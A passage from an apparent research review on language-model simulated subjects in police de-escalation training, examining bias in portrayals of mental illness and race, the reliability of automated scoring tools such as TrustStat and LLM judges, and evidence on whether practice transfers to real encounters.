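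Giving the model a longer biography barely helps. Haase and colleagues gave models a full case history, a clinical summary, or just a diagnosis with a few numbers. This choice explained about 1 per cent of the variation in scores, compared with 49 per cent for the choice of model. In *The Average Patient*, however, profiles specifying which symptoms a particular real person had and which they lacked restored half to two-thirds of the natural variation in simulated interviews.

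Police trainers could do the same in a persona, such as a man who hears voices, sleeps normally, trusts his sister, has never hurt anyone and will answer if the officer gives him time. Specifying that he sleeps normally and has never hurt anyone matters as much as specifying the voices, because a model may otherwise substitute details more typical of the diagnosis.

Neither study tested schizophrenia, autism or intellectual disability, and a questionnaire is very different from a shouted exchange on a pavement. But both studies found the pattern in every model tested, so developers should assume it applies to simulated subjects in police training until a test shows otherwise.

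### Danger that the description never mentioned

In police training, the most harmful trait a model could add to a simulated subject is a tendency to violence. In *Analyzing LLM Reasoning to Uncover Mental Health Stigma*, Sankar, Nafar and colleagues (2026) at the online therapy company BetterHelp gave eight models short descriptions of fictional people and asked questions such as whether they would spend an evening with them. They extended the stigma test of Moore and colleagues by examining the models' written reasoning as well as their final answers. One description was of a man who hears voices and paces his room at night. One model wrote in its reasoning that he posed "potential risks during social interaction", and it refused to socialise with him.

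Most assumptions of danger involved schizophrenia or alcohol dependence. Models also gave acceptable final answers after reasoning from a stereotype, so a developer who checks only the answers would miss part of the problem. In designs such as ResistClient, the model reasons about the character's state before acting on it, so reasoning that treats the diagnosis as a threat may lead the character to behave threateningly.

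The evidence has weaknesses. Some of the questions invited speculation about violence by asking how likely the person was to be violent. Claude Opus 4.5 labelled most of the reasoning and was also one of the models tested. A separate description of psychosis received fewer stigma labels than most other conditions, so the result may depend heavily on wording. The models also judged a man with schizophrenia rather than playing him, which is a different task.

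Suppose, though, that the stereotype does carry over. An officer has dealt with ten people with psychosis on duty, and one of them threatened him. He then completes 40 practice sessions, and the simulated subject threatens him in 20. If he gave real and simulated encounters equal weight, his estimate of the risk would rise from 10 per cent to 42 per cent (21 out of 50). Officers know the sessions aren't real, so the actual effect should be smaller, and no one seems to have measured it. But even a modest shift could lead an officer to give orders sooner or keep a hand near a weapon, and either could escalate the encounter.

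Human role-play carries this risk too, since trainers choose dramatic scenes. Software increases the risk mainly by making practice cheap enough to repeat every month. One remedy is to include sessions in which a person with a serious mental illness is a witness, a victim of theft or lost, and nothing dangerous happens.

A model may also fail to portray a disability because it has information the character lacks. A deaf man may ignore a shouted order because he can't hear it, but in a simulation the model receives the order as text and has to write as if he hadn't heard it. It may mistakenly have him obey, or have him refuse, which makes him seem defiant. A more reliable design would withhold the officer's words from the prompt until the officer does something the man could perceive, such as writing a note. A man with an intellectual disability who says "yes" to a question he hasn't understood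 is harder to simulate, because the model has to keep his responses consistent with that misunderstanding for the rest of the scene.

### Race as a label and race as a way of speaking

Evidence is mixed on whether a model portrays a character more harshly when the prompt says he is Black. Keough (2026), in *Plausible Patients, Impossible Populations*, asked four inexpensive models for the depression scores of people in 120 demographic groups. The models overstated depression in every group that could be checked against American survey data, by 2.8 to 5.5 points on a 24-point scale. But they did not exaggerate the racial gap. Black adults in the survey scored 0.33 points higher than White adults on average, whereas simulated Black adults scored about 0.14 points lower than simulated White adults.

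A trainer would struggle to notice such errors because the individual patients looked plausible. Among those with elevated scores, 97.3 per cent met a basic diagnostic rule for depression. Keough suggests that racial bias may appear more in the stories models write about people than in their questionnaire scores, but leaves the question open.

*Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch* (2026) also found mixed results. It tested 11 models on five kinds of call and described the suspect as a Black man in one version of each. This description had no significant overall effect on the models' responses to a bicycle theft, a stabbing or a street fight. For a drunk, aggressive man outside a bar, it escalated the responses slightly in English and had no significant effect in Mandarin. In the fifth scenario, it made the responses milder in English. The stabbing and the fight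 may be poor tests because they call for a strong response whoever the suspect is, so a developer would learn more from ambiguous scenes.

Dialect has a more consistent effect. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026) had 19 models rate texts in African American Vernacular English (AAVE), a dialect with its own regular grammar, and in standard American English. All 19 rated the AAVE texts as less professional and angrier, and their writers as less educated. The difference in anger ratings was smaller and was statistically significant in only nine models.

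*Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) describes earlier work in which models portrayed people in positive or sanitised ways when a prompt named their race, but judged them negatively when only their dialect suggested it. A plausible reason is that alignment training teaches models to be careful around explicit mentions of race. However, explicit labels do not always reduce bias. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) found that naming the dialect made the bias worse for every model and trait tested.

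These studies mostly tested how models interpret text, not how they write dialogue for a simulated subject. A model that associates AAVE with anger might make a character angrier once he starts speaking it, but that is still a guess. Scarce data is another concern. *Dialect vs Demographics* cites estimates that African American Language makes up between 0.007 and 0.18 per cent of documents in major training sets, and evidence that the reward models used in alignment training tend to prefer other text. A model might therefore have a Black character speak in formal, standard English, or produce a caricature if the prompt specifically requires dialect.

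### What Axon's race test can detect

Axon tested its characters for racial bias by changing only the race descriptor and running 869 test cases for each of five groups: Asian, Black, Hispanic, White and no stated race. It found no statistically significant variation in the replies and takes this as evidence that the system doesn't introduce racial bias.

How reassuring this is depends on how large a difference the test could have found. Axon does not publish the measure it compared, the size of any differences or how often characters were hostile. Suppose that it counted hostile replies, and that 10 per cent of replies were hostile for one group. The usual formula for the number of cases needed in each group is

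$$n = \frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{2\bar{p}(1-\bar{p})} + 0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}\right)^2}{(p_2-p_1)^2}$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two groups' true rates of hostile replies and $\bar{p}$ is their average. The 1.96 corresponds to a 5 per cent significance level and the 0.84 to an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. With $n = 869$ and $p_1 = 0.10$, $p_2$ has to reach about 0.144. The test would therefore reliably reveal a rise in hostility from 10 to 14.4 per cent, but not a smaller one. If the true rate were 12 per cent, the test would miss the difference nearly three times out of four.

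If the share of hostile replies rose from 10 to 12 per cent, a session of 52 replies, the average length in Axon's other test, would include about one more hostile reply. That reply could come when an officer is deciding whether to step closer. Axon would need about 3,840 cases per group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the rise, which should be feasible because software can generate the cases.

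The calculation treats the groups as separate samples. The test could have been more sensitive if Axon compared matched versions of each case, as its term "counterfactual analysis" suggests it might have. Correcting for comparisons among several groups would make the test less sensitive. Publishing the differences with confidence intervals would be more informative than stating that none was significant.

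Axon's test, as described, varied only a label in the prompt, not the character's name, dialect, voice or appearance. This is its main limitation, and a larger sample would not fix it. An officer in a headset sees a face and hears a voice but never sees the label. The earlier work on dialect also suggests that a model may be most careful when it is given an explicit label. A better test would keep the persona and the officer's lines the same, vary how the character speaks, and have people who don't know the test's purpose count the hostile replies.

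### Whom the DeEscalWild videos show

Fine-tuning on real encounters gives a model more varied speech to imitate, but it also passes on the demographic mix of the recordings. Hasan and colleagues estimate that 78.6 per cent of their corpus is in General American English and 12.9 per cent in AAVE, with non-native and other accents making up the rest. In their age estimates, adults of 30 to 50 account for 72.5 per cent, young adults for 18.0 per cent and older people for 7.1 per cent, and there is no category for disability.

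Most of these figures come from a language model that inferred people's characteristics from the conversation, including their dialect. The model may therefore count a Black man who speaks General American English as White. As a check, two people watched 100 of the videos and recorded each speaker's apparent race and gender. Their agreement on race was moderate, with a kappa of 0.63, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Hasan and colleagues rightly warn against treating any of these labels as a person's real identity.

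Mental health crises make up 6.3 per cent of the encounters, or about 95 of the 1,500. The true number is probably higher, because some crises are categorized differently. In one published transcript, a woman with delusions has entered a celebrity's property and insists she is his wife. She is in handcuffs, and her lines are confused and repetitive but contain no threats. By the end, she answers "Yes" when the deputy asks if she understands the charges. A model asked to invent "a psychotic trespasser" might well produce someone more frightening.

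The team's privacy rules mask medical conditions, medications and references to mental health, which removes some of what a model would need to learn from such encounters. The masking protects people who never agreed to appear in a training set. But if a man shouts that he has run out of his medication, the model may learn the shouting without the reason for it. Developers could restore some of the missing context by writing new scenes with people who have been through similar crises.

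If the language model that screened the transcripts rated AAVE as angrier, as the models in the annotation study did, calm encounters with AAVE speakers would also be more likely to pass the filter as tense. Hasan and colleagues could test this by checking whether the automated labels overstate tension more for AAVE speakers than for others in the 100 videos that people reviewed.

The tuned model's speech should be checked similarly. In both published sample replies, the tuned Qwen 2.5 has the civilian say "I didn't do nothing!", where Gemini writes "I haven't done anything!" or "I am not doing anything!" Double negatives are common in AAVE and in many other American dialects, so two lines are not enough to draw a conclusion about race. But if the model used this grammar mainly when a character defied the police, officers could learn to associate the grammar with defiance.

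### Callers whom role-players seldom represent

Conventional training has gaps, and simulation could fill some of them. Chen and colleagues reviewed 33 of the training scenarios used for Nashville's call-takers and found that only four concerned vulnerable groups, such as people with limited English. Experienced dispatchers play the callers in that training, and they can't easily imitate everyone who dials 911.

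One aim of Sim911 was to widen that range. Its 14 tags for callers include "unhoused", "non-native speaker" and "mental health". The model also receives samples of real calls, which should make its portrayals less stereotyped than tags alone would. The tags can still be wrong, since staff inferred many of them from the conversation. If a dispatcher mistook a frightened or drunk caller for a mentally ill one, the simulator would reproduce that mistake as an example of mental illness. The survey about the system asked only the department's own staff how well it simulated vulnerable callers.

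Software also makes it easy to change who plays the subject. In their trial of CIT, Watson and colleagues cast a Black man as the subject with psychosis, a Black woman as the one with mania and a White man as the suicidal one. They chose this casting because arrest and force were most likely in the first two scenes, and they wanted to be sure that any benefit of the training was not limited to White subjects. If the exercise were repeated every month, though, officers would keep seeing a Black man with psychosis and a metal pipe. A simulator could give each officer a different combination at almost no cost. A department could also use it to check whether its officers speak more harshly to a Black character than to a White one with the same lines.

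### What people with lived experience add

Some teachers on CIT courses have a mental illness themselves. A woman who has had a psychotic episode can tell a class that she didn't answer the officer because the voices were louder than he was. She can also say which of his sentences frightened her. A simulated subject can produce a similar explanation if an officer asks for one, but that explanation is also generated text and isn't based on a memory of the experience.

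In Crisis Intervention Team (CIT) training, officers also meet teachers with mental illness when those teachers are well. At work, officers mostly see people with serious mental illnesses on their worst days, and a simulator that generates only crises gives them more of the same. Watson and colleagues report that CIT-trained officers have better attitudes and less stigma towards mental illness. The course has many parts, so this finding doesn't prove that meeting these teachers changes attitudes, but it is a good reason not to replace those meetings with headset sessions.

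People with lived experience can shape scenarios even when they don't appear in them. Watson and colleagues drew on earlier interviews in which people with serious mental illnesses described their encounters with police. The expert advisers they list for the scripts came from policing, clinical practice and theatre. Axon does not mention anyone with a mental illness in its account of how it built and tested its characters.

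Even where there is no script to correct, people with lived experience could review the personas and a batch of recorded sessions. A batch is better because the faults that *The Average Patient* and Keough found appear only when someone compares many characters. Ten men with schizophrenia might each seem believable, but a reviewer who has the condition would be well placed to notice that all ten are suspicious of the police and that none has a job, a friend or a sense of humour.

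## Automated scoring of what officers say

When an officer practises alone, the software has to assess the conversation because there is no instructor to do it. Even when the simulated subject is believable, the score can teach a false lesson, because officers tend to repeat whatever earned them points.

### Three ways to score the same conversation

The simplest method is to match phrases. The developer lists phrases that count as good or bad, and the software counts them. If $s_t$ is the number of good phrases in the officer's turn $t$ and $f_t$ the number of bad ones, the score after $T$ turns is

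$$S = \sum_{t=1}^{T}(s_t - f_t)$$

This formula scores the officer's words against a list of phrases that includes "I hear you", "that must be hard" and "I'm here to help". It does not include anything the subject says. If Mark, the man at the kitchen table with the pills, says, "They gave my job to a kid I trained," an officer who answers "that must be hard" gets the same score as if Mark had said something else.

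| Officer's reply | Points | What it does for Mark |
|---|---|---|
| "I hear you. That must be hard. I'm here to help." | 3 | Very little, since it would fit almost anything he said |
| "You trained him yourself? How long were you there?" | 0 | Gets him talking about the job, after which he will hand over the pills |

If Mark then says he has already swallowed some of the pills, the first officer can repeat the same three sentences and earn three more points.

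The Arlington trainer uses a list like this to change the subject's mood. If it had also used the list to grade officers, the experienced officers in the pilot would have received no credit for 24 of the 26 remarks the researchers analysed.

An automated judge reads the whole transcript and follows written scoring instructions, so it can give an officer credit for asking about Mark's job and mark down one who keeps reciting the same lines. Testing is needed to establish whether it does this reliably.

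The software can also score the officer by the simulated subject's mood at the end. This sounds fairer, because it rewards results instead of vocabulary. But adding up the earlier equation for mood over $T$ turns gives

$$m_T = m_0 + a\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} q_t + bT + \sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\varepsilon_t$$

and only the term with $q_t$ depends on how well the officer spoke. If the subject calms down whatever the officer does (a positive $b$), an officer can raise the score just by keeping the conversation going. And if a phrase list sets the mood, as it does for the voice in the Arlington prototype, scoring by mood is mostly phrase matching again.

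An officer's de-escalation score can depend heavily on which model plays the civilian. In DeEscalWild's free-running conversations, the same model always played the officer, but Hasan and colleagues report average scores from 45.7 (a crisis that has merely paused) to 76.8 (a resolution) across the models that played the civilian. A second judge produced almost the same range, 44.8 to 75.2. So a department shouldn't compare the scores of officers who practised on different products, or on the same product before and after an update.

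Scores also varied a lot between scenarios. With the fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 playing the civilian, the standard deviation was 14.7 points. An average over ten randomly chosen scenarios would still have a standard error of about 4.6 points ($14.7/\sqrt{10}$), which is too large to distinguish two officers of similar ability.

### TrustStat and the Virginia Beach trial

TrustStat, software from Polis Solutions, already scores officers on real encounters using body-camera footage. Researchers have compared its scores with human coding of the same recordings.

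The recordings come from a randomised trial in the Virginia Beach police department, in which some officers took de-escalation training immediately and the others waited a year. *Police de-escalation training and its effects on communication* (McLean, Bussey and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the training changed how officers talk, which is how it is supposed to reduce force. Nix, in *Does De-Escalation Training Actually Reduce Police Use of Force?*, notes that almost no earlier study had measured whether officers used the skills they had learned. In the trial, human coders watched hundreds of clips from before and after the training. Trained officers were more likely to try to start a personal conversation and less likely to repeat commands. They also showed more empathy, but that difference was only marginally significant.

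For *Artificial intelligence in police research*, the team ran the same footage through TrustStat, which had no information about who had taken the training. It rates respect, calm, tone, clarity and rapport. Three of those ratings correlated with the human coding as follows:

| What the human coders recorded | Respect | Calm | Tone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officer tried to start a conversation | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.09 |
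| Officer repeated commands | −0.38 | −0.35 | −0.37 |
| Officer showed empathy | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.14 |

These correlations are modest. Squaring them gives the share of variation that two measures have in common, which is about 14 per cent for repeated commands and respect, and 5 per cent for empathy and respect. Several of the behaviours that people coded had no relation to any TrustStat rating.

TrustStat gave trained officers higher ratings for respect, calm and tone. It found no significant effect on any of the three behaviours that the human coders had measured, so it didn't reproduce the drop in repeated commands that they had found. Both methods support the researchers' general conclusion that the training improved communication, but neither confirmed the other's specific findings. The coders hadn't rated respect, calm or tone, so it isn't known whether they would have noticed the improvement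 TrustStat reported.

The correlations are also too weak for one set of results to explain the other. If training reduced repeated commands by 0.3 standard deviations, and respect changed as the correlation implies, respect would rise by only $0.38 \times 0.3 \approx 0.11$ standard deviations. TrustStat probably detected something else as well, perhaps a softer voice, which would be a real benefit of training that a coder counting commands would miss. But TrustStat is weak at detecting specific acts, such as asking a man about his dog, because they barely affect an overall impression of calm.

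Unlike the other ratings, clarity rose when officers gave more commands and fell when the coders noted empathy, so an officer who practised to improve it might learn to give more commands. A department that added the five ratings together would partly cancel out what it was trying to measure.

Polis also created the training that the trial evaluated. The software couldn't single out trained officers, but the company's idea of good communication may have shaped both the training and TrustStat. If so, officers may have learned the habits that TrustStat scores highly, and a test with another company's software would be more convincing. Polis declined to tell the researchers how TrustStat produces its scores, citing trade secrets. The researchers recommend such tools only as a first pass, to find patterns that people then examine.

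### A high score for involving a man who barely spoke

*Multi-Modal Analysis of Body-Worn Camera Recordings* (Dolly, Hansen and colleagues, 2026), a federally funded validation of TrustStat, describes what goes into the software's ratings but not how much each part counts. The researchers worked with Polis, and several of the company's staff co-wrote the report. TrustStat looks for up to 24 features of the officer's language. For respect, these include apologies, thanks, greetings, titles and the absence of swearing. The software combines the language features with tone of voice and facial expressions to rate procedural justice, which means treating people fairly and letting them have their say.

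In the test, 66 people rated ten videos from Dallas: 30 community members, 13 police supervisors, and 23 academics and graduate students. The groups' median ratings ranged from 90.5 to 93.0, and TrustStat's was 89.49. The differences weren't statistically significant, and Dolly and colleagues take this as evidence that the software scores the videos much as people do.

That conclusion doesn't follow from the test. TrustStat's original scores ran from −0.02 to 0.26, and the team rescaled them to the range of the human ratings before comparing medians. Similar medians also don't show whether the software and the raters gave high scores to the same videos. If people gave ten videos the scores 1 through 10 and a program gave them the same scores in reverse order, both medians would be 5.5.

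A chart of the scores for each video is better evidence. TrustStat and the human groups agreed reasonably well on most videos, but differed widely on the two in which someone appeared to be in a mental health crisis. In one of these, officers attend to a person lying on a pavement. On a scale from 3 to 21, the human groups gave the officer between 11.3 and 11.5 for participation, while TrustStat gave 17.2.

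In both videos the distressed person said little or nothing. Dolly and colleagues suggest that the software may be more sensitive to signs of involvement, or that people discount those signs because of tone. A simpler explanation is that most of the language features for participation are things the officer says, such as greetings, questions and offers of a choice, which the officer can say while the other person stays silent. The phrase list has the same weakness, though this system is far more elaborate, and here the weakness appeared in the kind of encounter where officers most need de-escalation.

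The test videos were also easy cases, because the selection rules excluded force, traffic stops, noisy scenes and heavy accents. TrustStat interprets all speech by the norms of standard American English, so an officer who is courteous in another dialect could lose points, a possibility the validation did not test.

### How closely automated judges match experts

DeEscalWild reports the most impressive figure from police research, a correlation of 0.81 between an automated judge and two human experts. The experts rated 12 scenarios, each with five different models playing the civilian.

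If the correlation was calculated from one average per scenario, the 12 points give a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 0.44 to 0.94. If it pools all 60 conversations, much of the agreement may come from how easy it was to tell the untuned models, which sounded like office assistants, from the tuned ones, which didn't. The judge did worse on a subtler distinction. It scored the fine-tuned Llama 3.2 about the same as Gemini 2.5 Flash, whereas the experts marked Llama down because some of its replies were emotionally flat.

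The experts and the judge were rating how realistic the civilian was. That score can be high even when the officer does a terrible job, and an angry reply to a rude officer should raise it. The two experts advised on the scoring criteria for the simulated conversations, but Hasan and colleagues report no comparison between expert ratings and the judge's de-escalation scores. The 0.81 figure is therefore a reason to trust the judge's ratings of simulated civilians, but it is almost no evidence that the judge can grade officers.

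Training for doctors and counsellors offers closer evidence, because the judges there rate the professional. *Scalable AI-based clinical communication training and automated assessment* (Hasan, Epstein and colleagues, 2026), from a separate team at the University of Rochester, describes a system in which clinicians talk to a simulated patient and receive automated feedback. Its judge, GPT-5.4, scores how well the clinicians empower the patient, speak explicitly and show empathy. The judge's overall scores correlated 0.76 with the average of the human ratings. Individual human sources correlated between 0.63 and 0.83 with the others, so the judge agreed with people about as well as a typical human rater did. The judge read only transcripts, while the human raters had taken part in the conversations or could watch recordings. This suggests that raters can find much of what they look for in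 the words alone.

The correlation for speaking explicitly, however, was only 0.43. The older GPT-4.1 reached 0.60 on that skill, but the team chose GPT-5.4 for its combined performance and low error. The same choice may be a poor one for police training, because officers need to be explicit when they ask Mark whether he plans to kill himself. Inaccurate scoring can also obscure progress. Clinicians' scores for empowerment and empathy rose between their first and second sessions, but their explicitness scores did not change significantly, and the Rochester team acknowledges that the judge may be part of the reason.

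Model judges can also give scores that are far too high, which would leave an officer little reason to practise again. The August 2026 version of *Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment* (Kiuchi, Fujimoto and colleagues, 2025) compared four recent models with 15 counselling experts on 18 simulated sessions in Japanese. The experts rated overall quality at about 2.95 out of 5 on average. The models' averages were between 1.17 and 1.93 points higher, and the highest was Gemini 3.5 Flash's, at 4.88.

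Some judges gave almost the same score each time they scored a transcript, but this consistency did not make their scores closer to the experts' scores. A trainer who checks a score by running the software twice may just get the same wrong score again. The counsellors in these sessions were themselves language models from 2024, and the judges may score human speech differently.

An automated judge that scores too generously can still be useful for comparing groups. *Rolling With Resistance* (2026) tested one on real therapists' replies to clients who were arguing against change. Replies from sessions that experts had rated as good averaged 1.56 for attunement to the client, compared with 0.49 for replies from poor sessions. The researchers still avoid relying on any single rater's absolute scores. Police trainers could similarly compare this year's recruits with last year's on the same scenarios,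 without using the scores to pass or fail individual recruits.

None of these studies tested what happens when people choose their words to raise their score. A developer could test this easily by writing one script for an officer who recites sympathetic phrases and ignores the answers, and another for an officer who listens well and uses plain words. If the first officer scores higher, the scorer isn't ready for use.

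### Who sees the scores

TrustStat lets users filter results by individual officer. Dolly and colleagues propose using such ratings in performance evaluations and in early-warning systems, which flag officers whose conduct may need attention. The company behind TrustStat describes it more modestly in a Police1 article, as "not in the business of telling who's right or wrong". Both descriptions can be accurate, but the department decides how to interpret an officer's ratings once supervisors can look them up. Arnold Ventures' *Can AI Improve the Use of Police Body-Worn Cameras?* describes a randomised trial of automated footage review under way in three departments, which may show how this works in practice.

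Scores from practice need more protection than scores from real calls. Officers learn by trying things that fail, and those who expect a sergeant to see every failure have a reason to choose easy scenarios or recite safe phrases. No maker of a police simulator seems to have published how long it keeps scores or which supervisors can see them. This matters in Fort Worth, where a training system being tested scores officers' words, according to WBAP.

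The DeEscalWild licence forbids using the corpus to score officers' performance. Nothing published shows that the Fort Worth trainer uses the corpus, but a department that wanted to grade officers using a simulated subject trained on DeEscalWild would have to address that restriction.

No court seems to have ruled on whether a score from a simulated subject must be disclosed. In American criminal cases, prosecutors must give the defence material evidence that helps the accused, including evidence that undermines a police witness. A low empathy score reveals little about an officer's honesty, so it would probably rarely qualify. Disclosure is more likely in civil cases. Under *City of Canton v. Harris*, a 1989 Supreme Court decision, a city can be liable if its failure to train officers amounts to deliberate indifference to people's rights. A plaintiff's lawyer could cite a year of poor scores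 that nobody followed up, and a city could cite high scores as proof that it trained the officer well. Either side would then have to explain what the score measures, and the vendor of a product like TrustStat might refuse to tell them.

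## Whether practice with a simulated subject changes conduct on the street

A good score in a headset simulation has little value unless the training changes how the officer later behaves with real people, an effect trainers call transfer. Some conventional de-escalation courses have achieved transfer in randomised trials, so simulators should meet the same standard.

### What conventional courses have achieved

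The strongest result comes from Louisville, Kentucky, where 1,049 officers took a 16-hour version of ICAT with lectures, discussion and practice scenarios. *Reassessing Police De-escalation Training* (Engel and Cherkauskas, 2026) reports that use of force fell by 28 per cent, injuries to the people police dealt with by 26 per cent, and injuries to officers by 36 per cent.

The trial had a stepped-wedge design, in which groups of officers take the course at different dates, in random order, until everyone has taken it. In each period, researchers compare the groups that have finished the course with those still waiting. A typical model for such data is

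$$\ln \mathbb{E}[Y_{gt}] = \alpha_g + \tau_t + \theta D_{gt}$$

where $Y_{gt}$ is the number of times group $g$ used force in period $t$, $\alpha_g$ allows for busier groups, $\tau_t$ allows for anything that affected the whole city, such as a quiet winter, and $D_{gt}$ is 1 once the group has taken the course. A 28 per cent fall means $e^\theta = 0.72$. If trained and untrained officers answer the same calls, a trained officer may calm a scene for both, and the model will then underestimate the effect.

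Engel and Cherkauskas looked for studies that measured conduct in the field and had a proper comparison group. They found eight:

| Police department | Hours | Scenario practice | Use of force | Injuries to the public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Louisville | 16 | Yes | −28% | −26% |
| Indianapolis | 8 | No | −20% | −25% |
| Chicago | 16 | Yes | −23% | Not measured |
| Camden County | Not given | Yes | −40% | Not measured |
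| Tempe | 10 | Yes | No overall effect | −58% when officers used force |
| Cincinnati | 12 | Yes | No effect | No effect |
| Fayetteville and Tucson | 13 to 27 | Video exercises | No effect | Not measured |
| Virginia Beach | 11 | Online practice | No effect | Not measured |

The Camden figure comes from comparing the department with others in New Jersey, and an analysis of individual Camden officers found no significant effect. Engel also led the trials in Louisville, Indianapolis and Cincinnati, so the review is partly an assessment of her own work, though it does include her clearly disappointing result from Cincinnati.

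Use of force fell by a fifth in Indianapolis even though the city dropped the scenarios from its course, while Cincinnati kept them and saw no change. These results are a reason to doubt that practice is what makes the training work, although the cities and courses differ too much to show that practice is useless. A simulator replaces only the practice part of a course, and none of the eight studies isolated what that part contributes.

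The best argument for more practice is that the effects of a course seem to fade. In Louisville, Indianapolis and Cincinnati, officers reported using their new skills less at follow-up than they had at first. Supervisors may matter as much as practice. Indianapolis officers whose supervisors reinforced the training were 1.7 times as likely to report using the skills often, but fewer than a quarter of supervisors said they frequently reinforced it.

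### Tempe, and why force is hard to measure

The trial in Tempe, Arizona, examined how officers treated people as well as their use of force. Researchers randomly assigned squads so that 109 officers took a locally designed course in early 2020 and 107 did not (White, 2024, *The Design, Delivery, and Evaluation of Police De-escalation Training*). Officers also watched five short refreshers at roll call.

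The researchers then telephoned 282 people who had recently dealt with a Tempe officer. Trained officers scored better by a statistically significant margin on 16 of 28 measures, including how fairly and patiently they had treated the person. Chance alone would produce one or two such differences. The answers overlap, since someone who found an officer patient will probably also call the officer calm, but 16 is still a lot. Body-camera footage of randomly chosen encounters also showed that trained officers made more effort to build rapport and sounded condescending less often.

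The average time trained officers spent at encounters in which they used force also rose, from 57.7 to 72.8 minutes, while the untrained officers' average fell from 76.1 to 61.1. The groups started about 18 minutes apart, though, so some of the change may be unusually low and high averages returning towards normal.

Overall use of force did not differ significantly between the groups. The pandemic had cut it by more than half in both, which left only 320 incidents after the training. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a change in the rate of force, a simple trial with two equal groups needs

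$$|\ln r| \ge 2.8\sqrt{\frac{1}{E_1}+\frac{1}{E_2}}$$

where $r$ is the trained group's rate divided by the untrained group's, and $E_1$ and $E_2$ are the expected numbers of incidents in the two groups. With 320 incidents in all, $r$ has to be about 0.73 or lower. Tempe could therefore reliably detect a fall of 27 per cent, about the size of Louisville's, but could easily miss a smaller one. White recommends that evaluators also measure tactics and fair treatment, because force and injuries are too rare to shift easily.

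### What virtual-reality studies have measured

Most research on police simulators has not followed officers beyond training. Engel and Cherkauskas call virtual reality untested for de-escalation, although they also cite a study in which virtual and live scenarios improved officers' skills equally. That study compared skills in exercises, so it doesn't show how the officers behaved on duty.

Muñoz, Lavoie and Pope (2024), in *Psychophysiological insights and user perspectives*, observed ten SWAT-trained officers from a Virginia department during a single virtual-reality session. Each officer answered a call from a man who believed the people who had recently broken into his home were coming back. At one point the man picked up a frying pan to protect himself. A live actor used a headset and motion trackers to play the man, so no language model was involved. The man grew calmer if the officer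 listened and offered choices, and more agitated if the officer shouted or drew a gun.

The officers' average heart rate rose from 89 beats a minute at rest to 105 during the scene. That suggests the scene was stressful, but walking may explain some of the rise, because the officers stood still for the resting measurement and then walked around a virtual flat. The team also tried to record sweating, a sign of arousal, but got usable data from only two officers.

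The five of the ten officers who drew their guns averaged 25.4 out of 42 on a scale of de-escalation skill, and the five who kept them holstered averaged 27.6. The gap could easily be chance, because the groups were small and individual scores varied by about six points. Muñoz and colleagues suggested, based on the other heart measurements, that officers who kept their guns holstered managed stress better. It is equally possible that drawing a gun caused the stress, or that seeing the man as dangerous caused officers both to feel stressed and to draw.

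In 2026, a similar study put 11 officers in Canada through a scene with a virtual person in early psychosis. As in the earlier study, the officers' heart rates rose. Sensors on their faces also recorded muscle activity, which the researchers used to estimate how pleasant or unpleasant the officers found each moment. This research may help designers make scenes suitably stressful, but neither study tested whether practice improved officers' skills or their conduct on duty.

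People may find it harder to apply a skill under pressure if they learned it in comfort. *The utilization of virtual reality in the training of de-escalation of aggression*, a review of 15 papers from health care and other public services, notes concerns that virtual aggressors don't feel as threatening as real ones. *Using High-Fidelity Virtual Reality for Mass-Casualty Incident Training by First Responders*, a review of exercises for disasters with many casualties, likewise found that virtual reality caused less stress than live exercises and warned that this could make it harder to transfer skills to real incidents. It advises using virtual reality alongside live exercises, which also seems sensible for police.

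There is even less evidence for subjects voiced by a language model. Hasan and colleagues say their DeEscalWild benchmark tests whether a simulated civilian is plausible, not whether talking to one trains anyone. They warn against treating it as validated for field training and call transfer to real encounters an open question. Nobody seems to have published a trial in which police practised with a language model and researchers then observed them on real calls.

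### Practice without feedback

*Can LLM-Simulated Practice and Feedback Upskill Human Counselors?* (Louie, Shah and colleagues, 2025) reports the nearest randomised trial, which recruited 94 novice counsellors in the United States and Britain, each with less than a year of experience. Everyone had a ten-minute text chat with one simulated patient, practised for 20 minutes with another, and then chatted for ten minutes with a third. During the practice, half the group could also see feedback from a second model on their strengths, along with suggestions for better replies.

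A program then measured the share of each trainee's messages that used a skill well. The figures for empathy, reflections and questions show how that share changed between the opening and closing chats. For suggestions, the program counted poor ones, so a decrease is an improvement.

| Skill | Practice alone | Practice with feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Empathy | −9.6 points | +5.4 points |
| Reflections (restating what the patient has said) | +1.4 | +3.7 |
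| Questions | +2.4 | +6.6 |
| Poor suggestions | −5.9 | −5.5 |

Empathy fell by a statistically significant amount in the group that only practised. The same people became more confident in their listening skills, going from underrating their performance to slightly overrating it. This could be dangerous in police work, because an officer who listens less and feels more capable has little reason to ask for help.

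Louie and colleagues offer a convincing explanation. Their prompt told the simulated patients to resist advice, and both groups learned to give less bad advice. The patients did not react differently to empathetic messages, and trainees without feedback gradually stopped sending them. In the equation for a simulated subject's mood, the patients' sensitivity to the trainee, $a$, was close to zero for empathy. The trainees seem to have learned accurately how the simulated patients responded, but those responses to empathy were unrealistic.

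The trial does not prove that practice caused the fall. Every trainee met the three patients in the same order, and the last one was less forthcoming, which may have drawn more questions and less empathy. The trial had no group that spent the 20 minutes doing something else, so it cannot show how much of the fall came from the change of patient. The randomised comparison is more secure because both groups met the same final patient. Those who had received feedback did better by 15 percentage points.

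Even that gap may overstate the benefit. The program that scored the chats and the model that gave the feedback were both trained on the same set of expert-labelled conversations, so trainees who followed the feedback may have picked up habits that the scorer was particularly likely to reward. The final test also took place the same day, with another simulated patient, so the trial did not measure transfer to real clients.

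At least 88 of the 94 trainees rated each simulated patient as authentic. A department that chooses a simulator because officers find it realistic could therefore still buy one that worsens their performance.

Feedback can also teach the wrong thing. One trainee with experience of addiction work found the advice on a father with a drug problem "a little scary", because it kept recommending empathy when the trainee would have been calling child protection. Officers sometimes need advice to step back, get behind cover, or stop talking and act.

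### From simulated children to real interviews

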